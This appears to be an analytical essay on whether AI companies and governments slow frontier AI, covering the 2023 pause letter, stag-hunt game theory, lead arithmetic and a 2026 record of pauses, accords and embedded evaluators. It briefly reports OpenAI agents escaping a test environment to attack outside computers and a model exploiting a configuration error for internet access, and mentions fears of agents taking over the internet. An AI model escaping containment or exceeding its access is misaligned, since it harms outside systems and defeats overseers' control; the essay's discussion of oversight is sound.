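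Grace (2022), in *Let's think about slowing down AI*, collected valuable technologies that people had slowed for safety or ethical reasons. For example, American regulators barred human trials of strep A vaccines from the 1970s to the 2000s, although the infection killed about 500,000 people a year. Korzekwa (2023), in *What we've learned so far from our technological temptations project*, draws on detailed studies by Grace's research group, AI Impacts, of nuclear power, trials that deliberately infect volunteers, and geoengineering, which is deliberate intervention in the climate. The group puts the value of geoengineering at $1 trillion to $10 trillion a year by mid-century. Such sums exaggerate the temptation, because no single government or company would collect most of the benefit.

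Grace also argues that an AI system likely to destroy its makers is worthless to them, so they have no economic incentive to build it. This holds only for makers who believe in the danger, and makers may disagree about it.

### The 2023 pause letter

On 22 March 2023, the Future of Life Institute's *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023) called on all AI laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. OpenAI had released GPT-4 eight days earlier. The open letter, which has 31,810 signatures, called for a public, verifiable pause that included every key developer, and for a government moratorium if the companies would not agree. A footnote lists human cloning, inheritable changes to human genes, eugenics and gain-of-function research, which can make germs more dangerous, as technologies that society had already paused.

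The Future of Life Institute's *FAQs about FLI’s Open Letter Calling for a Pause* (2023) also cited the Asilomar conference of 1975, where biologists who had halted some experiments on recombinant DNA agreed on rules for resuming them. But those biologists worked mostly in universities, had few products to sell and depended on public grants, through which the American government then enforced its safety rules. The United States also paused some gain-of-function research in 2014 by withholding federal money, and ended the pause in 2017. The funder's influence makes both cases closer to the patron explanation than to a company giving up profits on moral grounds.

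No leading company agreed to pause. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said the letter was "missing most technical nuance about where we need the pause", according to SiliconANGLE (2023). He added that OpenAI was not training GPT-5 and would not do so for some time. He did not say that OpenAI was giving up anything it was ready to do, although from outside his statement could look like compliance. Elon Musk signed the letter although he had founded an AI company on 9 March, according to eNCA's *Elon Musk forms X.AI artificial intelligence company*. By July he had launched it (Fortune, 2023) and had reportedly bought thousands of Nvidia processors for it.

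The Future of Life Institute, which organised the letter, explained the companies' behaviour by calculation. It thought the laboratories would like a pause but felt competitive pressure to continue. A year later its co-founder Anthony Aguirre wrote that they "have not paused" and had if anything sped up (Aguirre (2024), in *The Pause Letter*). He concluded that governments would have to impose safety from outside. Dan Hendrycks, director of the Center for AI Safety, drew a similar lesson from Anthropic, whose founders had left OpenAI because they thought it careless. He thought they were doing the same thing as OpenAI within two years, so he wanted a "pause button" that did not depend on goodwill, as Analytics India Magazine reports.

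The episode is evidence against a strong norm in 2023, but the letter's aim may have been more modest. Max Tegmark, the institute's president, said he had never expected an immediate pause and wanted to make it respectable to discuss one (Albergotti (2023), in *Author of ‘pause AI’ letter reflects on its impact*). He proposed an approval agency like the one for drugs, and controls on large computing centres like those on plutonium and enriched uranium. He also thought China's leaders would restrain their own companies out of self-interest, because a superintelligence could overthrow them.

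### The trouble with chosen successes

A list of technologies that people resisted cannot show how often people resist, because nobody knows how many tempting technologies there were in all. If Maas's 160 candidates all proved genuine, people would have resisted half of the total if there were 320 tempting technologies, but only one per cent if there were 16,000. Maas points out that unbuilt technologies leave few records, so the true number resisted may be higher, but the total would still be unknown.

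Barnett, Besiroglu and Erdil (2025) object more specifically, in *The future of AI is already written*, that societies could restrict nuclear power because coal, oil and gas did the same job, and could forgo human cloning because it would take decades to bring any competitive advantage. They say the real test is a technology with quick, overwhelming and irreplaceable advantages. Their example is nuclear weapons, which many countries built despite international efforts to prevent it. They also point to encryption software, which spread worldwide in the 1990s although the American government tried to restrict it. All three run a company that aims to automate work, so they gain if people believe that automation is inevitable. The Cosmos Institute calls their view "technocalvinism" and replies that societies have steered technology before.

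Both sides can cite the nuclear record. Only nine states have the bomb today, far fewer than once worked on it or considered it. But many of those that gave up had American protection instead, although Sweden had no formal guarantee. The Soviet Union and China, which could not rely on a protector, built the bomb. Great powers have mostly shown restraint by not using weapons they already had, which is a weaker precedent for companies and governments deciding whether to build more capable AI.

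### How AI differs from weapons

Private companies build most frontier AI, the most capable general models at a given time. A general who opposes a weapon cannot take the arsenal to a competitor, but AI researchers can resign and start a rival company, as Anthropic's founders did. Staff pressure may therefore restrain one company but also create a new competitor.

Companies can also profit from AI without any hostile use by selling stronger models to millions of customers, whereas a warhead in a silo earns nothing. A commenter on *Muddling along is more likely than dystopia*, a post that discusses nuclear power as a precedent, estimates that a developer can train and deploy an AI system within a year and break even a few years later. Maas acknowledges the problem. He thinks restraint came more easily when a technology took a long time to develop and yielded no profitable products along the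 way, when a single institution was in charge, or when the public was hostile, and that AI has these features weakly or not at all.

AI development has no boundary as clear as a nuclear explosion. The 2023 letter drew its line at systems "more powerful than GPT-4", and its authors suggested measuring power by the amount of computation used in training. But better algorithms let developers get the same results from less computation. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith uses an estimate that the computation needed for a given level of performance halves about every eight months. At that rate, a fixed limit would allow about eight times as much effective computation after two years.

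Finally, a state that builds a bomb mainly fears what its enemy will do, but an AI developer may also fear losing control of its own system. That seems to favour restraint, but stopping reduces the danger only if others don't build the same thing. How much risk a developer adds by building therefore depends on what it expects its rivals to do.

### An arms race or a stag hunt

Joe Carlsmith published the essay *On restraining AI development for the sake of safety* in March 2026. He works at Anthropic but wrote in a personal capacity. He uses "capability restraint" to mean limiting how fast AI becomes more capable, so that safety research has time to keep up.

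People often describe AI competition as a prisoner's dilemma, in which each side does better by racing whatever the other does. Carlsmith argues that it may instead be a stag hunt, in which each side wants to go slow if the other does and to race if the other races. In his example of two rival countries, the chance of human extinction is 50 per cent if your country builds superintelligence alone, 60 per cent if the rival builds it first, and 10 per cent if neither rushes. In that last case, the resulting world order lies somewhere between the ones the two sides would impose.

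To see when his argument holds, suppose your government values a world it leads at 10, a world its rival leads at 4, a shared order at 7 and extinction at 0. If both race, each has an equal chance of finishing first. The table shows the expected value to your government.

| | Rival goes slow | Rival races |
|---|---|---|
| You go slow | 90% of 7 = 6.3 | 40% of 4 = 1.6 |
| You race | 50% of 10 = 5 | Average of 5 and 1.6 = 3.3 |

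Going slow is better if the rival goes slow, and racing is better if it races, but this depends on how bad the rival's victory would be. With these risks, and with a shared order valued halfway between the two victories, going slow together is better than racing alone only if a world led by the rival is worth more than a ninth as much as a world you lead. A government that considers defeat as bad as extinction would race even against a rival that had stopped.

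In a stag hunt, each side may refuse to cooperate only because it expects the other to refuse. In September 2026, Scott Bessent, the US Treasury secretary, ruled out a pause "because the Chinese won't pause", according to Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026). If Chinese leaders reason the same way, both countries will race even if both would prefer to slow down together. Carlsmith adds that some leaders may not believe in the danger at all, in which case they would race whatever they expected the other side to do.

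Agreement would also require verification, a way for outsiders to check that promises are kept. Advanced chips come from a few suppliers and large data centres are hard to hide, so inspectors could monitor computing power. Algorithmic research is much easier to conceal, and Carlsmith compares the problem to the secret Soviet germ programme. At the eight-month rate, a cheat with a tenth of the leader's computing power could catch up with a paused leader in a little over two years, and one with a hundredth in about four and a half. Algorithmic progress might slow during a pause, or AI systems that do research might speed it up. Carlsmith therefore thinks a pause of a few years is much more realistic than one of several decades.

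He also takes the harms of restraint seriously. An international body strong enough to stop AI projects could abuse its power, and its inspectors might leak secrets to rivals. Democracies might lose ground to authoritarian states. Delay would also postpone medical and other benefits, but he roughly estimates that each extra year of delay is worthwhile if it lowers the risk of catastrophe by somewhere between 0.1 and 1 percentage point.

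### How long a lead lasts

A developer can also slow down alone. Carlsmith distinguishes "burning a lead", or slowing without falling behind, from "dropping out of the race", or accepting being overtaken. Simple arithmetic shows how long a developer can burn a lead.

Suppose a developer is *L* months ahead, meaning that its rival will need *L* months to reach the developer's present position. The developer slows to a fraction *f* of the rival's pace. Each month the gap shrinks by 1 − *f* months, so the rival draws level after

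*L* / (1 − *f*) months.

A nine-month lead at half pace lasts 9 / 0.5, or 18 months.

| Leader's pace | Months until the rival draws level | Progress the leader makes, in months of full-speed work | Extra time gained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full stop | 9 | 0 | 9 |
| Half the rival's pace | 18 | 9 | 9 |
| Three-quarters of the rival's pace | 36 | 27 | 9 |

The last column is the same in every row because slowing gently spreads the lead over a longer period without making it larger. A developer nine months ahead can gain nine extra months for safety work, however it spreads them out. If it wants to keep a three-month lead, it can gain only six, and at half pace it must speed up again after a year.

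The formula assumes that the rival keeps a steady pace, but a rival that learns from the leader's products may slow when the leader does. If it fell to three-quarters of its old pace while the leader worked at half, the nine-month lead would last 36 months instead of 18. Overestimating the lead is the more dangerous mistake. A developer that thinks it is nine months ahead but is only four months ahead will lose its lead after eight months at half pace, perhaps without noticing if the rival keeps its best model secret. Recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems do much of the work of building more capable successors, could also make a lead of a few months much more valuable, so a developer would give up more by slowing down.

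Companies can slow down for longer before rivals catch up if they act together. Suppose the leading company is two months ahead of its nearest domestic competitor, but the country is nine months ahead of foreign rivals. The company alone can work at half pace for four months before it loses its lead, while a national rule could let all the domestic companies do so for 18 months. This is one reason to be more optimistic, as Carlsmith is, about domestic regulation than about international agreements. The size of the American lead over China therefore matters to any national policy.

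### Waiting to learn

Time is useful only if the developer or regulator does something with it. *Technology Speed Limits* (Koh and Sanguanmoo, 2026) studies one use, learning whether the technology is dangerous. In its economic model, a technology is either good or bad for society and nobody knows which. A company learns by developing or deploying the technology on a larger scale, and by waiting while evidence accumulates. It cannot reverse an increase in scale, so if it finds out too late that the technology is bad, it cannot undo the harm.

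An invented example shows when waiting is valuable. A technology has a 70 per cent chance of being good, with a gain of 10 a year at full scale, and a 30 per cent chance of being bad, with a loss of 20 a year. Full deployment is worth 7 − 6 = 1 a year on average, or 2 over two years. If waiting a year revealed whether the technology was good, society could deploy it in the second year only if it was, for an expected gain of 7. If waiting revealed nothing, deployment in the second year would be worth only 1, so society would lose 1 by delaying. If the only way to learn was a trial at a tenth of full scale, the trial would still be a good choice, because its expected value over the two years is 6.5 even with a bad technology remaining at that scale.

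Koh and Sanguanmoo model a company that gains disproportionately if its technology succeeds or bears too little of the harm if it fails, so it is too willing to take risks. The company also knows at least as much as the regulator. The paper proposes an adaptive speed limit, a cap on the scale the company may reach by each date, which the regulator revises as evidence arrives. The company pays nothing while it stays under the cap and faces a prohibitive penalty above it. The regulator sets the cap at the scale it would choose if it controlled the technology itself.

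Their first theorem shows that this rule gives the best worst-case result, whatever the company privately learns and however its interests diverge from society's within the model. A company that likes to gamble but stays below the cap probably has a good reason, such as bad news or a wish to keep its options open, and society benefits from its caution. Their second theorem shows that, if the number of possible scales is finite, the speed limit is the only rule with this worst-case result that is also time-consistent, meaning the regulator never has reason to replace it later.

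The model has one company and no foreign rival, so it fits a government regulating at home or an effective worldwide agreement, but not a country that is losing its lead while it waits. The argument for waiting also depends on learning about the danger first, so it gives no reason to wait if only larger systems can reveal that danger. Koh and Sanguanmoo judge in hindsight that the 2023 letter calling for a pause was premature, because stronger systems had caused no significant harm and building them had taught people a great deal. They allow that going slowly could also give safety researchers and lawmakers time to make a harmful technology safe. That was the main purpose of the proposed pause, so their verdict on learning does not fully answer the letter.

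### What each explanation predicts

The weapons cases suggest that how an actor behaves on AI will depend on why it holds back. The table sets out these predictions for comparison with what companies and governments did in 2026.

| Explanation | Companies | States | What would count against it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Norm | Give up revenue or their lead while rivals continue; staff resign or refuse risky work; researchers and customers shun a company that breaks the rule | Limit their own projects without asking for anything in return; criticise reckless allies as well as rivals | Companies abandon limits as soon as a rival passes them, and lose no staff or customers |
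| Patron | Slow down or speed up as governments, investors and chip suppliers require | Weaker states follow whoever supplies their chips and protection; the United States and China obey nobody | Companies or dependent states defy a patron at serious cost |
| Calculation | Slow down only while rivals do the same or while they have a lead; slow more after frightening evidence | Accept limits they can verify, or slow down only while safely ahead | An actor keeps slowing after losing its lead to a rival that is still racing |
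| Nothing given up (baseline) | Promise not to do what they cannot yet do or sell | Ban uses that their armed forces do not want | An actor shelves a finished system that its customers or army wanted |

Patrons of AI companies can push them towards restraint or towards racing. A government could use chip supplies or contracts to restrain a company, as the United States used loans to put pressure on South Korea over its nuclear programme. But investors want returns and a government may want to beat a rival, so a company that depends on them may have to race even when it thinks it should slow down. The patron penalty in the earlier inequality for weapons would then become a penalty for holding back.

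Conditional restraint (holding back only while rivals do the same or while one keeps a lead) most obviously suggests calculation, but it doesn't prove that the actor has no moral concern. In Carlsmith's stag hunt, a company that cares only about preventing extinction might still race if it thought its rival's system would be more dangerous. The best evidence for a norm would be a company that stopped even though it would lose its lead and could not expect to influence its rivals.

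Frightening evidence could also lead to restraint for different reasons. An AI accident could make officials revise their view of the danger, as the Chinese and Indian nuclear tests did, or anger the public so much that companies feared disgrace more than the technology. The order of events would help separate these explanations. A company that slowed after a worrying internal test, before outsiders knew of it, would be responding to the danger or to its conscience, while one that slowed only after the news became public may have been protecting its reputation.

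## AI companies promise to slow down, 2026

No leading AI company paused when the Future of Life Institute asked in 2023, but several soon promised to stop if their models became dangerous enough. In September 2023 Anthropic published its Responsible Scaling Policy, which defined levels of danger by what a model could do, such as help an amateur make a biological weapon. The company promised to pause training if its safeguards fell behind its models' abilities. OpenAI published a similar framework that December. In May 2024, at a summit in Seoul, sixteen companies promised not to develop or deploy a model at all if they could not keep its risks below thresholds they would choose themselves.

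These promises required no sacrifice at first, because no model was near the thresholds. As models came closer, the companies added exceptions. In April 2025 OpenAI reserved the right to relax its requirements if a rival released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. In February 2026 Anthropic dropped its promise to pause even if its rivals did not. Jared Kaplan, its chief science officer, told TIME that such commitments made little sense while competitors raced ahead. Anthropic now spoke of delaying development if it both led the race and thought the risk of catastrophe significant. According to *What's Happening Now*, the new policy commits Anthropic to openness and to matching rivals' safety efforts, but leaves it much less constrained.

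Both revisions made restraint depend on what rivals did, as the calculation explanation predicts, though a moral motive is still possible. A promise that lapses when rivals race gives outsiders little protection when they most need it.

### The dispute with the Pentagon

In the same week of February 2026, Anthropic kept a different limit at some risk to itself. Its defence department contract, worth up to $200 million, excluded mass surveillance of Americans and fully autonomous weapons, which attack targets without a human decision. The department demanded the right to use Claude, Anthropic's AI model, for all lawful purposes. Officials said they had no plans for either use and that a supplier should not decide how the armed forces operate.

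Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, refused. He said that mass domestic surveillance was incompatible with democratic values, a moral objection. He also said that current AI was not reliable enough to control autonomous weapons, which is closer to a practical objection.

President Trump ordered federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's products. The defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, labelled the company a supply-chain risk, which was meant to keep its products out of military contractors' defence work. Within hours, OpenAI announced its own agreement with the defence department. Anthropic sued, and in March a federal judge in California blocked the measures while the case continued.

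Anthropic had defied a powerful customer while a rival took the business, which counts against the patron explanation and supports the norm explanation. But Anthropic had less to lose than it seemed. Its sales were running at about $14 billion a year, so it depended far less on the Pentagon than Seoul or Taipei had depended on Washington. The refusal also made it popular. Claude rose to the top of Apple's American download chart, and hundreds of Google and OpenAI employees signed a letter supporting Anthropic's limits. This approval suggests that other people shared the norm, but it also made refusing easier.

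Anthropic did not break with the security agencies. The Council on Foreign Relations' *Why Anthropic Is Sounding the Alarm on the Next Generation of AI* cites June reports that the company had placed half a dozen engineers with the National Security Agency for offensive cyber operations. The same month, the Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to block all foreign nationals from its two newest frontier models. The government wanted more freedom to use the models itself and less access for foreigners, but neither demand would have slowed the models' development.

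### A model held back, and a conditional call to pause

In April 2026 Anthropic declined to put a finished model, Claude Mythos Preview, on general sale. The model was unusually good at exploiting security flaws in software, so Anthropic gave it only to selected organisations to let them repair their systems first. In *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?*, Epoch AI (2026) found that the model's ability to exploit flaws was a real jump, about seven months ahead of the trend, but that its practical gain in finding them was unclear.

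Holding back a system that customers want is evidence against the baseline explanation, but the restriction was brief. On 9 June Anthropic launched Claude Fable 5, which The Decoder's *Dario Amodei's new essay reads like a Cold War playbook* describes as the first public model of the Mythos class. Fable 5's safeguards sent some requests to a weaker model. A company with a seven-month lead in hacking could wait two months and still be ahead, and an unprotected release might have brought blame and lawsuits. Calculation is therefore enough to explain the delay, though concern for other people's computers would have led to the same decision.

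Five days before that launch, Anthropic published *When AI Builds Itself*, a report warning that recursive self-improvement might arrive before institutions were ready. According to Fortune (2026), the company supported a pause only if several well-resourced laboratories in several countries stopped under the same conditions. Its reason for not stopping alone, quoted in Dawn, was that doing so "would change who the front-runner is" without creating the wider deliberation that was missing.

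In Scientific American's *Anthropic warns AI could soon start improving itself. Critics aren't convinced*, the mathematician Noah Giansiracusa said he did not think Anthropic's appeal was a genuine call to slow down. Fudan University's *Why is Anthropic Calling for a Pause in Frontier Model R&D?* (2026) noted that the company had reportedly filed for a stock listing only days earlier, at a valuation approaching $1 trillion. Anthropic gave up nothing by making the appeal, since no rival was likely to meet its conditions soon. Its reasoning was still coherent, because in the stag hunt that Carlsmith describes, a company may sincerely want everyone to stop and have good reason not to stop alone.

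### The September essay

Over the summer, a group of OpenAI's AI agents escaped from a test environment and attacked computers outside the company, alarming many researchers and politicians. *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training* (Heath, 2026) reports that the company paused frontier training and moved resources to safety. By 11 September, Sam Altman was discussing a joint voluntary pause with rivals (Siddiqui, 2026, *OpenAI seizes on rogue AI fears, pinkie promises it's being responsible*). OpenAI was also so short of computing power that it had stopped accepting new subscribers to its $200 plan, so it may have given up less than usual by slowing development.

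Employees were also applying pressure. Jacob Coxon, a researcher, left Anthropic that month, warning that AI could kill everyone by the end of the decade. Evan Hubinger, who leads some of Anthropic's safety research, echoed him. The norm explanation predicts that some staff will resign over risky work, but one researcher's resignation is weak evidence of what a company's leaders believe.

On 12 September, Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, called for pacing, or deliberately slowing frontier AI's progress without stopping it. He argued that AI had been advancing much faster since about the summer because it was helping to build its successors, and he feared that within 6 to 12 months a group of misbehaving agents could take over much of the internet. He thought a pause had made little sense in 2023, when researchers could learn little about the danger from the weak models of the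 time, but that the extra time would be useful with current models.

His plan had three steps:

1. Each frontier company gives outside evaluators lasting, employee-like access to its work.
2. Companies in democratic countries agree on safety standards and limits on the pace of progress, with government help where the law requires it.
3. Democratic governments try to reach agreements with authoritarian ones, including China.

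Anthropic committed itself to the first step alone. The other two depended on other people.

Berkowitz (2026) reports in *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* that the first rival responded within an hour, when Elon Musk, whose company SpaceX owns the laboratory SpaceXAI, wrote that "Dario is right". Altman agreed that afternoon, and Demis Hassabis, who chairs Google DeepMind, said that evening that the direction was correct. Altman soon promised to admit embedded evaluators as well.

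Endorsing a slowdown cost the companies little directly, but investors took the idea seriously. AI shares fell the following week, according to Martin's *Why AI's Biggest Rivals Are Suddenly Calling for Restraint*. Martin calls the situation a prisoner's dilemma, because neither Anthropic nor OpenAI wants to slow down without assurance that the other will not take advantage. Carlsmith's stag hunt fits that reluctance better, because in a stag hunt each side prefers to cooperate if it is confident the other will.

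Amodei also wrote that pacing within democracies "will be limited by the lead" they hold over authoritarian states, chiefly China, and that slowing by more than this would let Chinese projects pull ahead. Anthropic had made a similar case in a paper about 2028, urging America and its allies not to waste their advantage.

Amodei thinks an extra year or two before models reach critical levels of capability could greatly reduce the danger. But a country that slows down alone can gain only as much time as its lead, and Chinese developers seem to be months behind rather than years. Gaining a year or two would therefore require China to slow down as well, or tighter export controls to lengthen the American lead, and Amodei asks for both.

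### Charges of self-interest

On the night the essay appeared, David Sacks, an investor who advises Trump on AI, challenged the companies to slow down without waiting for the government. If they didn't, he wrote, the appeal was either "just another bid for regulatory capture", meaning an attempt by an industry to shape its own regulation, or an election-season trick.

In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) thinks Amodei is sincere but puts commercial ambition first. Anthropic was winning the race, and its proposals would require rivals to adopt testing practices it already had. Karpf adds that Amodei "is not worried enough to delay going public".

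The stock listings partly support his view. Altman said OpenAI would not list its shares in 2026 because it had too much safety work to do. Anthropic's shares began trading on 19 November, even though its leaked prospectus warned investors of "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity". *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) reports that OpenAI was still seeking at least $30 billion from private investors. Postponing the listing spared OpenAI the quarterly demands of public shareholders, but it still had to satisfy investors who expected growth.

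Amodei (2026) replied to such criticism in November in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, writing that Anthropic had often given up revenue or "substantial chunks of our commercial lead" for its mission. He calls the strategy a "race to the top", in which good practices attract recruits and customers and so push rivals to copy them. In *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Mowshowitz (2026) says he thinks Anthropic sometimes makes near-term sacrifices to do the right thing and sometimes doesn't, and that outside pressure occasionally forces its decisions. He also objects that a race to the top still speeds up the race towards superintelligence.

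The details of the proposed law are better evidence of motives than either side's account of them. A company that wanted friendly regulation would usually ask Congress to override stricter state laws and to protect firms that follow the federal rules from lawsuits. Amodei opposed broad limits on state law and said that complying with the rules should not shield a company from liability. Both positions would expose Anthropic to more costs, but they would do the same to its smaller rivals.

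### The antitrust obstacle

On 18 September chatbot subscribers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI. They alleged that the company leaders' public support for slowing down amounted to an illegal agreement among competitors, according to Associated Press' *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement on AI slowdown* (2026). American antitrust law generally forbids competitors to agree to limit what they offer customers, even if each could lawfully decide on its own to offer less. Amodei had asked the government for a narrow waiver for safety talks. Altman said OpenAI did not need to wait for an exemption or legislation before working on safety.

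Both men have a point. A company can delay its own model without breaking the law, so antitrust law is no excuse for doing nothing. But the law makes it risky for one company to tell another, "We will slow down if you do," which is the promise companies in a stag hunt most need. In *AI & Antitrust* (2026), most of the antitrust experts who answered a question from the US Chamber of Commerce opposed a formal exemption but welcomed guidance from regulators.

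### The White House Accord

OpenAI acted again before the government did. Around 20 September it paused training of its most advanced models after one of them used a configuration error to get limited internet access. On 28 September it delayed releasing GPT-6.1 Astra, which had become more persistent at its tasks but, in the words of the company's head of safety systems, "didn't quite meet the bar". Beaumont (2026), in *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns*, reports that OpenAI promised to resume training only when it was confident of additional safeguards.

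The pause lasted 11 days and ended on 1 October, according to Radar Digital's *OpenAI resumes AI training with internet blocked* (2026). By then, OpenAI had moved the work to environments without internet access. Reuters' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) is dated 24 October. If the public first learned of the restart then, outsiders could not have known for more than three weeks whether the company was still holding back.

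The order of events suggests that OpenAI paused because it feared visible failure. On 29 September The New York Times reported that OpenAI executives had dismissed internal safety warnings months before the company's models began attacking outside systems. If the report is right, OpenAI did not slow down when it was warned privately, but did so after outsiders could see the damage. The 11-day pause still put OpenAI at a real disadvantage in such a close race, and the company needed the time to repair a weakness that could have harmed it again.

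That same day, at the White House, OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and Nvidia signed the one-page White House Accord on Super Intelligence. It calls for "four layers of controls and auditing", including outside evaluators and independent oversight by company boards. Trump called it "morally binding" and praised the industry's self-policing. Basu summarises the terms as instructions to press ahead, sound optimistic and let the companies police themselves. Amodei told reporters it was only "a start", while Sacks presented it as proof that the companies were accepting responsibility.

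The accord is voluntary and does not limit how fast companies develop AI, so signing it required little sacrifice. The patron explanation fits best because the companies rely on the government for contracts, export licences and permission to build. Unusually, though, the government asked them to promise some oversight without slowing down. Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises* reports that Washington was considering making the accord legally binding.

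### Evaluators inside the companies

Embedded evaluators matter because rivals learn little from a pledge that nobody can check. On 15 October Anthropic said it had given six staff of METR, a non-profit that tests AI systems, access similar to that of its own employees. Anthropic cannot veto their reports but can require narrow redactions (Anthropic, *An update on independent evaluators*, 2026). In mid-November OpenAI announced agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. These evaluators also publish independently, though OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask them to delay publication.

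Karpf expected such arrangements to fail. Amodei had compared the evaluators to the supervisors inside banks, and Karpf replied that banks admit supervisors because the government makes them. He argued that evaluators who earn a fraction of what the engineers beside them earn will eventually apply for jobs at the companies they evaluate, or will be outmatched. He thought a better comparison was Arthur Andersen, the accounting firm that approved the energy company Enron's books before Enron collapsed.

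So far METR has behaved like an independent auditor. On 20 October it called Anthropic's report on the risks of its models "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment", although it agreed that the current risk was probably low. On 5 November it estimated that Anthropic's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, mostly because AI was helping with the research. METR published both assessments in the month before Anthropic sold shares to the public, when criticism was especially unwelcome.

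But Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, saying that it could help other developers go faster. That reason may be good, but the redaction also shows that Anthropic controls the arrangement. Anthropic could end the access, whereas a bank could not shut out its supervisors. Admitting critics is still a bigger concession than signing the accord. It does not slow development by itself, but it would let others verify a slowdown.

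### Fourteen days and six weeks

The clearest sacrifice by any company that year came on 30 November, when Amodei announced that Anthropic would not begin pretraining its next models until January, at least six weeks later than planned. Pretraining is the first and largest stage of training, in which a model learns to predict enormous amounts of text. Anthropic would use the time to improve the new model's alignment and to protect its weights, the numbers that store what it has learned, from theft. *Anthropic’s next model slips to January as Amodei seeks a speed limit* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the company also paused general release of new frontier models until it had better filters against misuse. It was moving more than 100 technical staff to safety and security work, including some of the senior people who make models more capable.

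Amodei said that no incident had prompted the delay (Lotz, 2026, *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails*). OpenAI had stopped after something went wrong, whereas Anthropic apparently stopped before anything did. This makes it more plausible that Anthropic was responding to the danger than that it was simply limiting damage. Reputation could still have played a part, because Sacks had publicly dared the companies to act and a new Congress was preparing to regulate them.

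Six weeks is a substantial delay in a race whose American leaders are, by Amodei's account, rarely more than a few months apart. It matters less given the speed-up that METR found. A company that improves its models twice as fast as before and loses six weeks of work in a year would still make as much progress that year as it used to make in 92 weeks. Anthropic also did not stop all its work, and during the delay it could still sell Claude Fable 5.2, its newest public model.

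The second measure concerned recursive self-improvement. After training any model that advances the frontier, Anthropic will wait 14 days before using it in research to make later models more capable. The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (2026) reports that the wait may get longer. Amodei proposed a wait of 60 to 90 days for a federal law, according to Radar Digital's *Anthropic delays AI training and proposes speed limit* (2026).

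An invented schedule shows how much the length matters. Suppose a company trains a new frontier model every 90 days.

| Length of wait | Days per cycle when researchers can use the newest model | Share of the cycle |
|---|---|---|
| 14 days | 76 | 84 per cent |
| 60 days | 30 | 33 per cent |
| 90 days | 0 | None |

If the company had to wait 90 days, it would always be using the previous model to build the next one, but it would lose little from a 14-day wait unless the evaluators found a serious problem in that time.

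Anthropic is therefore willing to wait alone for roughly a sixth to a quarter as long as it would if the law also bound its rivals. The calculation explanation predicts this gap. A company that held back only from conviction would have less reason to make the length of its wait depend on others, although it might think that a longer wait would hand the lead to someone more reckless. The 14-day wait is still longer than calculation alone requires, since no rival had promised to do the same.

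### How to measure a limit

Altman and Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, published their own proposal later that day. They wanted the laboratories to agree on limits on how far AI may exceed human ability, and to raise each limit only after showing that their safeguards were adequate. They said they would rather never build superintelligence than surrender human control. The Next Web's *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (2026) reports that OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, suggested measuring ability by perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text.

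Perplexity measures how well a model predicts the next word in a text, and a lower score is better. A model that gives each correct word a probability of one in eight has a perplexity of 8, while one that gives each a probability of one in four has a perplexity of 4. An agreed limit would forbid laboratories to build models that score below a set perplexity on a standard text.

Kaplan replied on 4 December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*. He published Anthropic's perplexity figures and offered to collaborate, but argued that perplexity misses much of what makes models capable and is easy to manipulate. Companies could also get round the limit through reinforcement learning, in which a model practises tasks and is rewarded for success. This can make a model much better at hacking or programming but no better at predicting ordinary text. Computing power is a poor substitute,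 because most of the Claude models released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, used fewer than 10^26 operations, and California's 2025 safety law for frontier models applies only above that number.

The two proposals would also affect competition differently, because a limit on the speed of improvement keeps the leader ahead, while a common stopping point lets the companies behind catch up. Karpf's suspicion that Anthropic favours rules that suit it has some force, since its speed limit would tend to preserve its position. OpenAI's limit would help whoever was second, which might be OpenAI. This matters even if both proposals are sincere, because each company will find it easier to accept the other's motives than the other's preferred rule.

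### What the other laboratories did

Google DeepMind has announced no comparable delay, despite Hassabis's endorsement. In October it reported no significant speed-up in its progress from AI. But in an interview published on 29 November, the day before Anthropic's announcement, its chief, Koray Kavukcuoglu, called recursive self-improvement a major factor in its recent gains, according to The News International's *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases* (2026).

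Musk also gave his support without any known pause at SpaceXAI. He had signed the open letter in 2023 while founding a competing company, so his endorsement in 2026 was weak evidence of what SpaceXAI would do. Chinese laboratories did not join. DeepSeek released its V4.1-Flash model on 13 September, the day after Amodei's essay.

| Company | What it is known to have given up | What it kept doing |
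|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | At least six weeks of pretraining; 14 days' research use of each new frontier model | Selling its newest models; it listed its shares in November |
| OpenAI | A pause in August and 11 days of its most advanced training in September; a timely release of GPT-6.1 Astra; a 2026 listing | Launching products; by December it was selling GPT-6.2 Astra |
| Google DeepMind | No delay announced | Using AI to help improve Gemini |
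| SpaceXAI and Meta | No delay announced; both signed the accord | Developing competing models |
| DeepSeek | Nothing | Releasing new models |

A DeepSeek researcher, Liu Shengyu, explained in a blog post why he continued his work. AI would soon match him at his specialised programming, he wrote, but if he slowed down, other companies would build the same models and end his career anyway. He also did not want Anthropic to control the most advanced AI. *How Chinese AI Radicalizes* (Zhang, 2026), which translates the post, does not present him as speaking for DeepSeek, but his reasoning resembles Anthropic's argument that a lone pause only changes who leads.

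For most of the industry, the record best fits calculation, since the companies that said they wanted to slow down mostly waited for an accident, a lead or a common rule. Anthropic's November delay is harder to classify. The company slowed while Google DeepMind continued, as the norm explanation predicts, but it was also at or near the front, so it may have had enough of a lead to delay. Its February policy had made leading the race a condition for delay.

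### Two discoveries kept secret

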